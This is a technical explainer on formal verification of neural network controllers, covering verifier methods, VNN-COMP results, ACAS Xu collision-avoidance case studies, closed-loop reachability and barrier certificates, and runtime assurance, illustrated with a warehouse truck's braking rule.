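Verifiers automate both parts of this proof. Bound propagation is the calculation of ranges layer by layer, and the better versions of it use straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line u(z - l)/(u - l). In the example l = -1 and u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

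y ≤ (x₁ - x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ - x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the proof is complete without any splitting.

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z), but the slope affects how tight the resulting bound on the network is. For x between 0 and 1, the maximum of x - ReLU(2x - 1) is 0.5. A slope of 0 or 1 gives an upper bound of 1, while a slope of one half gives x - (2x - 1)/2 = 0.5, which is exact. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest between verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step search similar to the one used to train networks. Other tools pass geometric shapes called zonotopes or star sets through the layers, which also preserves the connection between units.

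In larger networks even good bounds are often too loose, since the errors of one layer carry over to the next. Verifiers then use branch and bound, in which they split the problem into parts, calculate bounds for each part, and split any part again if its bounds don't settle the question. They can split on the sign of a unit, as above, or on the range of an input. If the example's square of inputs is cut into four quarters, plain interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1 in each.

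Constraint solving treats the network as a system of constraints and checks whether any solution violates the property. Each ReLU unit with input z and output r needs a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, and the constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ and r ≤ z - l(1 - δ). These force r = z when δ = 1 and r = 0 when δ = 0. For the example, the solver adds y > 1 and finds a contradiction for all four settings of the two δ variables. NeuralSAT, another competitor, also records why a combination of signs failed so that it can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

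A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always proves or disproves a property given enough time. Bound propagation alone can be sound but is not complete. Adding splitting makes it complete for ReLU networks because they have a finite number of units. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, repeat the developers' claim that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is sound and complete.

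### Why the worst-case cost grows exponentially

Each unit whose sign can vary within S doubles the number of cases. The truck's network has 64 hidden units, so there could be up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of signs, or about 18 billion billion. Splitting the inputs also produces a number of parts that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input gives 4 parts for the truck, 32 for a network with five inputs, and 2³⁰⁷² for one that reads a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

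The actual number of cases for the truck's network is far lower because the network has only two inputs, distance and speed. Each unit in the first layer changes sign along a straight line in the plane of these inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece, the 32 units of the second layer also change sign along straight lines, dividing it into at most 529 smaller pieces. The network therefore consists of at most 529 × 529, or about 280,000, flat pieces, which a computer could examine one by one.

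No known verifier is fast on every neural network. The benchmark *SAT ReLU*, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed to the competition, shows why by encoding logical puzzles called 3-SAT formulas as networks. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for a formula's variables satisfies all of its conditions. Manino translates a formula with v variables and c conditions into a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, so that the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest of those.

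Verification is usually easier than the worst case. Four verifiers solved all 100 of Manino's networks, which have up to 100 variables. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a counterexample for each of the 50 networks that had one but proved none of the other 50 safe. A tool needs only one input to refute a property, but to prove it, the tool must show that no input violates it.

### ACAS Xu

Researchers developed most of these methods on neural networks from aviation. ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the ACAS Xu decision logic as a large numeric table. Engineers trained neural networks to imitate the table because it needed too much memory. *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020)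 gives the sizes as 2 GB for the tables and 2.4 MB for the networks, and the networks are small enough for the computers in older aircraft.

The system consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which the intruder appears, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

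In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a constraint solver for ReLU networks, and tested it on these networks. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that Katz's group verified about 50 safety-related properties. One example is that the system should not alert if the intruder is distant and much slower than the system's own aircraft. To turn this into a query, an engineer has to define S by choosing numbers for "distant" and "much slower", and define T by requiring that the score for "clear of conflict" be the lowest of the five.

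Ten of these properties became a standard benchmark. The competition checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A baseline tool without branch and bound proved only 54 of the 139.

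*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) calculates the region where each advisory is safe, instead of starting from a list of properties, and uses Reluplex to search for advisories given outside their regions. The regions come from a model of how aircraft move, much as the truck's braking rule comes from its stopping distance. The search found thousands of unsafe counterexamples. The networks imitated a notional policy, so that number does not apply to ACAS Xu itself, but the result suggests that how people obtain properties matters as much as the speed of the verifier.

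ACAS Xu is also an unusually favourable case because engineers can check a network's advisory against the original tables. The truck's developers have no such reference. The results above also concern single advisories. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) examines the closed-loop question of whether a sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, for five of the 45 networks.

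### Marabou and the Boeing network

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (2023) examines a network that Boeing developed with reinforcement learning. Liu, Cofer and Osipychev exported the trained weights and wrote the expected behaviour as linear constraints on inputs and outputs. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, then turned each query into a satisfiability problem. They also analysed the network's robustness, meaning how far its output changes when an input changes slightly.

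One result confirmed what the engineers expected. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction and dangerously close, at less than 2,750 m. In another geometry, the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. Simulations could have missed this if few of the training encounters had a similar geometry, and Cofer lists improving the reinforcement learning as a question that the analysis raises.

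The proof about parallel flight can directly support a goal in the safety case. The counterexample refutes a goal, and the developers then have to find out why the property fails. The training may have covered such encounters too little, or the property may require a turn where another response would be better. The aircraft may also never reach that state because the network turns it away earlier, but the developers would have to prove this separately.

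*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* also applies formal verification to Boeing's systems, using a verifier called Venus on two of them to find the conditions under which they operate safely or to generate counterexamples.

### The present reach of the tools

VNN-COMP runs all verifiers on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. In the main track of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%). The share solved varies widely between benchmarks.

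| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
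| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool handled lattice networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, but it timed out on many vision transformers a thousandth of that size, which are a more complicated type of image network. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set. Queries for image classifiers cover small changes to single pictures, whereas those for ACAS Xu cover wide ranges of distances and speeds. All 36 solved queries about traffic signs produced counterexamples, so no tool proved any of those classifiers robust on any picture.

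These shares describe the benchmarks and are not an estimate for a new network. The tools' developers vote on which benchmarks count in the main track, which may favour problems that the tools can handle. However, the organisers of some benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, removed the queries that simple bound propagation could prove.

Developers can sometimes make a camera-based controller easier to verify by reducing its inputs. The taxiing controller in the table steers an aircraft using images. Its designers joined it to a second network that generates the image from four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network applies to the real aircraft only if the generated images resemble what the camera records.

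For a controller as small as the truck's, speed is no longer an obstacle. Cofer, who worked at the aerospace company Collins, reached a similar conclusion for aviation in 2023. He thought engineers might be able to show that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs have no unintended behaviour, but that they could not yet do so for complex networks that interpret images.

### Whether the verifier is right

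Verifiers, like other programs, contain errors. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

The scoring can also miss false proofs, because a tool loses points for one only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Act, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, although the winner proved only 123. The proposers of that benchmark had removed queries for which they could find a counterexample, so other tools were unlikely to refute Act's proofs. The proofs may be correct, but on a different benchmark seven of Act's 72 answers were wrong.

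Some tools report a property as "proved" on evidence that would not count as proof in a safety case. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has an optional method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor therefore needs to know both which tool was used and its settings.

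Running a second verifier gives some protection if the two share little code. SuperSimple, the baseline tool, relies on the same bound propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the library is correct. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, as some verifiers already can. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, makes such proofs more urgent because its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. It gave no wrong answers in the contest, but an assessor has little other evidence that its code is correct.

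### Proving the truck's braking rule

To verify Goal 2.1, the truck's developers first have to write it in a form that verifiers accept. Many verifiers accept only linear constraints on the inputs, but the boundary of the rule, d = v²/8 + 2, is a curve. The developers divide the speed range into 20 strips, each 0.5 m/s wide, and replace the curve in each strip with the straight line between its end points. In the fastest strip, from 9.5 to 10 m/s, the line runs from 13.28 m to 14.5 m. Because the curve bends upwards, it lies below the line, so the 20 strips together contain every state to which the rule applies and extend past the curve by less than 1 cm.

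Because the network clips its final sum at -4, it commands -4 m/s² exactly when the sum before clipping is -4 or less. The developers require a sum of at most -4.01 so that small rounding errors on the truck's computer cannot change the command.

Suppose the verifier proves the rule for 19 of the 20 strips and finds a counterexample in the last. At 13.9 m and 9.9 m/s the sum is -3.6, but the rule applies up to 14.25 m at that speed. Constant braking at 3.6 m/s² would stop the truck in 13.6 m, so this state alone would not cause a collision. It still refutes Goal 2.1, and the argument for Goal 2.2 relies on full braking. The developers add similar states to the training and retrain the network. Since retraining can change every weight, they have to repeat all 20 proofs, which all succeed this time.

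### The proof in the safety argument

The result becomes a GSN solution, but it doesn't support Goal 2.1 alone. Four goals belong below it:

- Goal 2.1.1: "For every input in the 20 strips, the network file gives a sum of at most -4.01 before clipping."
- Solution 2, below Goal 2.1.1: "Verifier report on this network file, 20 of 20 strips proved."
- Goal 2.1.2: "The strips contain every state to which the braking rule applies."
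- Goal 2.1.3: "The verifier's proofs are correct."
- Goal 2.1.4: "The truck's computer reproduces the sum to within 0.01."

The argument about straight lines supports Goal 2.1.2, and a second, independent verifier supports Goal 2.1.3. Goal 2.1.4 is the counterpart of the AMLAS goal that the formal model represents the network. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the truck's computer rounds every intermediate result. The competition's results show the effect on a benchmark of 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, where α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one query received both answers. Neither tool lost points, probably because of a rule for borderline cases. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it receives full points, but a tool that claims a proof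 loses no points.

The truck's margin of 0.01 is a hundred times that tolerance, so rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is unlikely to matter. Mistakes in the surrounding code can cause much larger errors. If the program passes the speed to the network in kilometres per hour, or swaps the two inputs, the truck may crash even though the proof about the network file remains valid. For aviation, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for separate evidence about the trained model and about its executable equivalent in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. The truck's developers can run a dense grid of inputs through the installed software and compare each sum with that of the verified file. This is only a test, but it checks a much simpler claim than whether the truck brakes in time.

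The proofs do not cover inputs outside S. The strips end at 10 m/s, for example, so no proof would apply if a fault in the motor controller pushed a truck to 10.3 m/s. Each proof takes little compute, so the developers can extend the coverage to 11 m/s with two more strips. They cannot extend it to a sensor that returns no number, so the program has to catch that case before the network receives it. The proofs also do not remove threat T1, the wet floor, where full braking may not be enough.

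The proof also does not cover properties that nobody wrote down. At 8 m/s, for example, the network might brake gently at 15 m and accelerate at 12 m without violating the braking rule or R2. Checking some general properties can expose this behaviour even when nobody has specified the right command. One example is monotonicity, which here means that at the same speed, a shorter distance never leads to a higher acceleration. To check it, a verifier compares two copies of the network that receive the same speed but different distances. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express such comparisons.

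Monotonicity is itself a requirement, so someone has to decide whether a good controller should satisfy it. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of that benchmark when they published their report, so it is unclear whether the networks are flawed or whether a sound collision avoidance system would not be monotonic in these ways either.

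## Proving properties of the controller and its plant together

The 20 proofs about the truck's network show that it commands full braking wherever the braking rule applies, but not that the truck stops in time, because they do not model the truck. A closed-loop property is a condition on how the controller and plant behave together over time, such as "the truck never touches the obstacle while moving". To prove one, engineers need a model of the plant as well as the network, but far fewer requirements on the network.

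### Why fewer requirements are enough

An open-loop argument needs a requirement for every situation that matters and a reason to believe that these requirements are sufficient. A closed-loop proof needs only a set of initial states and a set of bad states. Any behaviour that avoids the bad states is acceptable, even if nobody described it in advance.

Before retraining, the truck's network failed Goal 2.1 in a state that would not by itself have caused a collision. To stay safe, the truck only needs to be able to stop in time after every step. At 10 m/s, a truck that meets this condition may hold its speed 14 m from the obstacle, must brake at about 2 m/s² at 13 m, and must brake fully only at 12.5 m. The braking rule requires full braking at all three distances.

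The weaker condition lets a controller brake at the last moment, as in threat T2, and a controller that does so hits the rack if the brakes are slightly weaker than expected. The two extra metres in the braking rule allow for some errors in the plant model, but a proof of the weakest condition leaves no margin for them.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue for the closed-loop approach. They say a correct and comprehensive specification of the network is usually unattainable, because example data specify its behaviour only at individual points. Even with a full specification, verification could fail because training does not guarantee that the network meets it. They therefore model the whole system and prove that it cannot reach a failure, without writing any requirements for the network.

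Somebody still has to list the bad states, and that list can have gaps. Clavière and colleagues list only a near collision with one other aircraft, so their proof does not cover collisions with terrain or a second intruder aircraft.

### Reachability analysis step by step

Reachability analysis calculates every state that the system can reach from the initial set and checks whether any of them is bad. An exact calculation is impossible for most systems. Clavière and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable when the plant's equations are nonlinear, so no algorithm can solve every case. Tools therefore calculate an over-approximation, a larger set that is guaranteed to contain all the reachable states. If this set contains no bad state, the system is safe.

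Suppose the truck starts 40 to 41 m from the obstacle at 8 to 8.5 m/s. These ranges form a box, which is the initial set.

The tool first bounds the network's output over the box, using the same methods as an open-loop verifier. Suppose the bounds on the command are 0 and +1 m/s².

Next it moves the box forward by one control step. After a tenth of a second the speed lies between 8 and 8.6 m/s. The truck has covered between 0.8 and 0.855 m, so the distance lies between 39.145 and 40.2 m. The tool also needs bounds for the whole tenth of a second, because a collision could happen between two measurements.

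The tool then compares the new box with the bad states and repeats the procedure. The box has grown from 1 m by 0.5 m/s to 1.055 m by 0.6 m/s. Some of this growth is real, but some comes from the shape of the box, which includes a state the truck cannot reach, 39.145 m at 8 m/s. Only a truck that started at 8.5 m/s gets that close. If the range of commands stays 1 m/s² wide, the box is 2 m by 1.5 m/s after one second. Eventually it may include a collision that cannot happen. If it does, the tool cuts the initial box into smaller ones and starts again, since smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

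### The ACAS Xu loop

Clavière and colleagues applied this procedure to the collision avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft described in the previous section. In their model both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks matter. The system's own aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder appears at the edge of the sensors' range, 8,000 feet (about 2.4 km) away, and flies in a straight line. The system issues an advisory every second. The proof must show that the intruder leaves the sensors' range without the system reaching a bad state, which is a separation of less than 500 feet.

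If the bounds on a network's scores leave more than one of the five advisories possible, the tool must follow each one that remains. In the worst case the number of boxes grows fivefold every second, to about 95 trillion after 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues kept at most five boxes by merging the closest ones that shared an advisory, which made the bounds looser.

They divided the initial positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. When the proof failed for a box, they split it into eight smaller ones, up to two times. In about 12 days of computation, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the initial states. Coverage was around 75% when the intruder approached from the left or right, and between 85% and 100% when it approached from other directions.

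The other 9.7% are undecided. The system may be unsafe there, or the boxes may have been too coarse to prove it safe. The 90.3% is a share of a grid and doesn't account for how often each state occurs, so nobody can convert it into a probability of collision per flight hour, which is how aviation states its safety targets.

### Collisions in the compressed prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the same system safe over its full range of speeds. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and perfectly.

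They worked backwards from the collisions, dividing all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active. They rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they could run the network on a finite number of inputs instead of calculating bounds on the networks.

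The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft controlled by the original networks, without rounding, also collided from the same starting points. In one case, a slow aircraft turns as soon as the intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way. In a worse case, the aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into the intruder's path. A third collision happens a few seconds after the angle to the intruder jumps from -180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the network's input caused it.

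Random simulation rarely found such cases. Across 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, about 1 in 88,000 ended in a near collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was about 1 in 21 million. None of those near collisions involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Researchers have proved many open-loop properties of these networks, including that the system commands a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The slow aircraft above also received a turn command, but it still collided. A property of a single advisory cannot show whether the turn comes early enough or whether a later advisory will reverse it.

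Open-loop proofs are still useful when the proved properties have been shown to be sufficient for safety. Goal 2.2 meets this condition for the truck, because every controller that obeys the braking rule stops in time under Context 2. The ACAS Xu properties came without such an argument, and Bak and Tran's result shows that unsafe behavior can go undetected when that argument is missing. Their result concerns an early prototype, so it is not evidence about the ACAS Xu equipment on aircraft.

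Bak and Tran also obtained a proof for aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It took about 32 minutes and has three limits. The speeds are close to the speed of sound and far above most of the system's range, which starts at 100 feet per second. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to install the rounding too. It rules out collisions only at one-second intervals, although two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the danger zone in half a second. Clavière and colleagues had criticised an earlier ACAS study for the same gap. Bak and Tran state that enlarging the sets would close it.

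### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time, such as 20 seconds in the study by Clavière and colleagues. A certificate covers all future time. It is a mathematical function whose conditions, once checked, prove that the closed loop stays in a safe set or settles at a target. Let x be the state, f(x, u) its rate of change under command u, and N(x) the network's command.

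A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target state x*. It resembles energy in a system with friction, and must satisfy

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 in every other state;
- ∇V(x) · f(x, N(x)) < 0 in every state other than x*.

The second condition means that V always falls as the system moves. ∇V is the list of V's slopes in each direction.

A barrier function h proves that the system never enters a bad state. It is negative in every bad state and at least zero in every initial state, and the command u must satisfy

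∇h(x) · f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross into the bad states.

For the truck, a natural choice is h = d - v²/8, the margin that remains after full braking. Its rate of change is -v - va/4. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes a ≤ 8h/v - 4. At 25 m and 10 m/s, the condition permits any command. At 16 m and the same speed, the truck has to brake at 1.2 m/s² or harder, and once h reaches zero it has to brake fully.

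This proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but the truck's network gives a command only ten times a second. Suppose the truck stands still 5 mm from the rack. Its speed is zero, so the condition -v - va/4 + 2h ≥ 0 holds for every command, including +2 m/s². That command moves the truck 10 mm in a tenth of a second, so the truck touches the rack. For a sampled controller, engineers have to prove instead that each command given in a safe state leads to another state in the safe set. The calculation behind Goal 2.2 already has this form, and its safe set contains the states with a margin above 0.5 m.

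### Controllers that learn within a certificate

A suitable h must be found before it can be checked, and finding one quickly gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid writing down h explicitly. They start from a small set of states that the system provably never leaves under a simple controller, and train a second controller to bring the system back into that set. A state counts as safe if this backup controller can return the system to the set within a fixed time without entering a bad state. For the truck, the small set would be "standing still" and the backup controller would brake fully.

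A third controller, trained for performance, may then give any command that keeps this return possible. At every control step, a calculation replaces any other command with the nearest permitted one. Nobody has to prove anything about the backup controller's network, because the calculation predicts where that network would take the system and checks the result. Yun and colleagues report 100% safety on tasks with up to 10 state variables, including a quadcopter that flies loops. Their guarantee assumes that the plant's equations are known exactly, that there are no random disturbances, and that the controller runs fast enough.

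Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) restrict the network further in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*. Their quadcopter has 14 state variables, and its network only selects one of several conventional controllers, each with its own certificate. If every choice is safe, the safety argument needs no requirement on the network.

Their proof does not yet support that conclusion. For each conventional controller k, they use V(z) = zᵀP(k)z, where z is the tracking error and P(k) is a matrix. They show that V changes at a rate of at most -α|z|² + βr², where α and β are positive constants and r bounds the disturbance from the planned path. They conclude that the quadcopter cannot leave the set V ≤ ρ if ρ > βr²/α, but this follows only if V is never larger than |z|². For example, if V = 4|z|², βr²/α = 1 and ρ = 2, then |z|² is 0.5 at the edge of the set, where the bound still allows V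 to rise. Multiplying the threshold by the largest eigenvalue of P(k), which is 4 here, repairs the argument.

Switching is a harder problem, because each controller has its own P(k) and therefore its own safe set. Suppose that controller A keeps the error (x, y) within x² + 4y² ≤ 4, so y never exceeds 1. At the point (2, 0) the network switches to controller B, whose certificate only guarantees that 4x² + y² does not rise above its current value of 16, so y may reach 4. A single V that decreases under every controller would solve this, but the separate certificates do not provide one. The quadcopter stayed safe in all the simulations, but this is test evidence, which is much weaker than the claimed guarantee.

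### Working backwards from the system property

We found the weakest condition on the truck's command by working backward from the requirement that the truck can always stop. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, available from NASA) automates this kind of calculation. In its example, an aircraft taxis along a centre line and must stay within 8 m of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

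The method splits the system into the conventional part, which engineers can model, and the camera and network, which they cannot. It then uses assume/guarantee reasoning, which requires that the conventional part be safe whenever the network's estimates satisfy a condition A, and that the estimates satisfy A.

To find A, a program lets the estimates take any value, however wrong, and explores every state the conventional part could reach. It marks the sequences of estimates that could take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. A allows every other sequence, so it is the weakest condition that guarantees safety.

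The results can serve as requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the aircraft's position and heading into three bands each. If the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and points right, the network may report that it is on the right and pointing right, on the right and pointing straight, or in the centre and pointing right. All three estimates make the controller turn left. The other six estimates could lead to an accident. Such a requirement is sufficient by construction, and it allows harmless errors that a requirement for accurate estimates would forbid.

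The method has a serious limit, because it does not prove that the camera and network satisfy A. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible. Developers can instead test whether A holds, or check it during operation with a runtime monitor. In the GSN diagram, the calculation therefore supports the goal that A is sufficient, but the goal that the network meets A needs separate evidence.

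That evidence may be poor. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In their published model, the network outputs the centre band 68% of the time when the aircraft is in the left band. For both versions of the network they analysed, the probability of having violated A rises towards 1 as taxiing continues. A monitor would keep the aircraft safe by stopping it, but every sufficiently long run would end in a stop.

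The model of the aircraft is also coarse. With three position bands, it does not distinguish a position 2.6 m to the left of the line from one 2.6 m to the right. Finer bands make the model larger. With 101 position bands it has 92,709 states, and the calculation takes 82 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect larger systems to run into this growth, which is the usual obstacle in checking such models.

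### The scale of current tools

Fewer tools exist for verifying closed loops than for verifying networks alone. The yearly ARCH-COMP event compares tools that verify systems with continuous physical behaviour, and one category covers neural networks used as feedback controllers. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) includes four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The category had five tools in 2025, also with 12 benchmarks. The 2026 competition for open-loop verification, which checks networks alone, had 13 tools.

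All four tools also took part in the *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation* (2026). This gives an assessor some confidence that others can reproduce the results, although reproducible results can still be wrong if the program has an error.

None of the published examples above has more than 14 state variables, and the largest was handled without analysing the network. Proofs have become much faster for some systems. An earlier proof for a simpler collision avoidance system, with the speed of both aircraft fixed, took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran proved larger networks with rounded inputs safe at the same aircraft speeds in about a minute on 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor hours. Running time is not a concern for the truck, which has two state variables.

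### The assumptions and their place in the diagram

A closed-loop proof replaces requirements on the network with assumptions about everything around it. Any of these assumptions can be false in the warehouse even if the proof is mathematically correct.

| Assumption | In the ACAS Xu proofs | For the truck | Place in the GSN diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model | constant speeds, turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second | distance shrinks at rate v, speed changes at rate a | context for the equations, and a goal that they are accurate enough |
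| Disturbance bounds | none | full braking delivers at least 3.9 m/s² | goal, supported by the brake test (Goal 3.1) |
| Sensing | exact | distance reading at most 0.1 m too high | goal, supported by the sensor checks (Goal 3.3) |
| Timing | advisory takes effect at once (Bak and Tran) or within a second (Clavière and colleagues) | command takes effect within 5 ms | new Goal 2.4, supported by timing measurements |
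| Surroundings | intruder flies straight | obstacle stands still | Assumption 1 and Context 2 |
| Initial states | intruder enters from outside a set range | margin above 2 m | Context 2, with a check before each trip |

A proof depends on the choice of plant model. *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) offers two models for the same networks, an idealised aircraft that turns instantly and a simulated F-16 fighter. A real aircraft has to roll before it turns, so a proof for the idealised aircraft does not carry over to a real one.

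The truck's bounds are tight because they share one margin. The braking rule leaves at least 0.5 m when braking starts. Brakes that deliver 3.9 m/s² instead of 4 use up 0.32 m of it at top speed, and a delay of 5 ms uses up to 0.08 m, which leaves only 0.1 m for error in the distance sensor. Goal 3.3 had allowed a sensor error of 0.5 m, which was correct as long as nothing else went wrong. The developers therefore have to reduce the allowed error to 0.1 m and set the limiter to take over whenever the brake test shows less than 3.9 m/s². If the network's command took effect a full control step late, as it may in the model by Clavière and colleagues, an accelerating truck could lose nearly 3 m of margin before the brakes responded, and the rule would fail.

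Context 2 originally described a truck with perfect brakes and sensors, so Goal 2 applied only to such a truck. The developers now replace that description with these bounds: "The speed reading is exact, the distance reading is at most 0.1 m too high, full braking delivers at least 3.9 m/s², commands take effect within 5 ms, the obstacle stands still, and the trip starts with a margin of more than 2 m." GSN doesn't require evidence for a context, but Goals 2.4, 3.1 and 3.3 supply it for three of the bounds. There is no evidence yet that the speed reading is exact, and an error of 0.1 m/s at top speed would shift the stopping distance by 0.25 m, which is more than the budget allows. The developers need either a better bound on that error or a larger constant in the braking rule, followed by new proofs for the network.

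If a proof covers only aircraft faster than 1,000 feet per second, or only 90.3% of the initial states, the context of the top claim must state the same limit, and the system must stay within it. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in a state they could not prove safe.

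## Adding a runtime monitor and a fallback controller

The proofs about the truck hold only while its brakes, sensors and surroundings stay within stated bounds, and the network may still behave in ways that the proved properties don't rule out. Goal 4 of the safety argument covers these cases with a runtime monitor, which checks a stated condition during operation, and a simpler, verified fallback controller, which takes over when the monitor triggers it.

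### The architecture

Engineers call this arrangement run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) divides the control system into two components. A primary controller proposes commands aimed at performance. An assurance mechanism passes each command to the plant if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe command as close to the proposal as possible. The primary controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as separating capability from authority. The network provides the capability, but its commands reach the motor and brakes only while the monitor's conditions hold.

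In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between a learned controller and a verified fallback. It repeats the same steps for every command:

1. It reads the state of the system and the command that the learned controller proposes.
2. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that command.
3. If so, it passes the command to the plant. If not, it hands control to the fallback.
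4. Once the system has recovered, it returns control to the learned controller.

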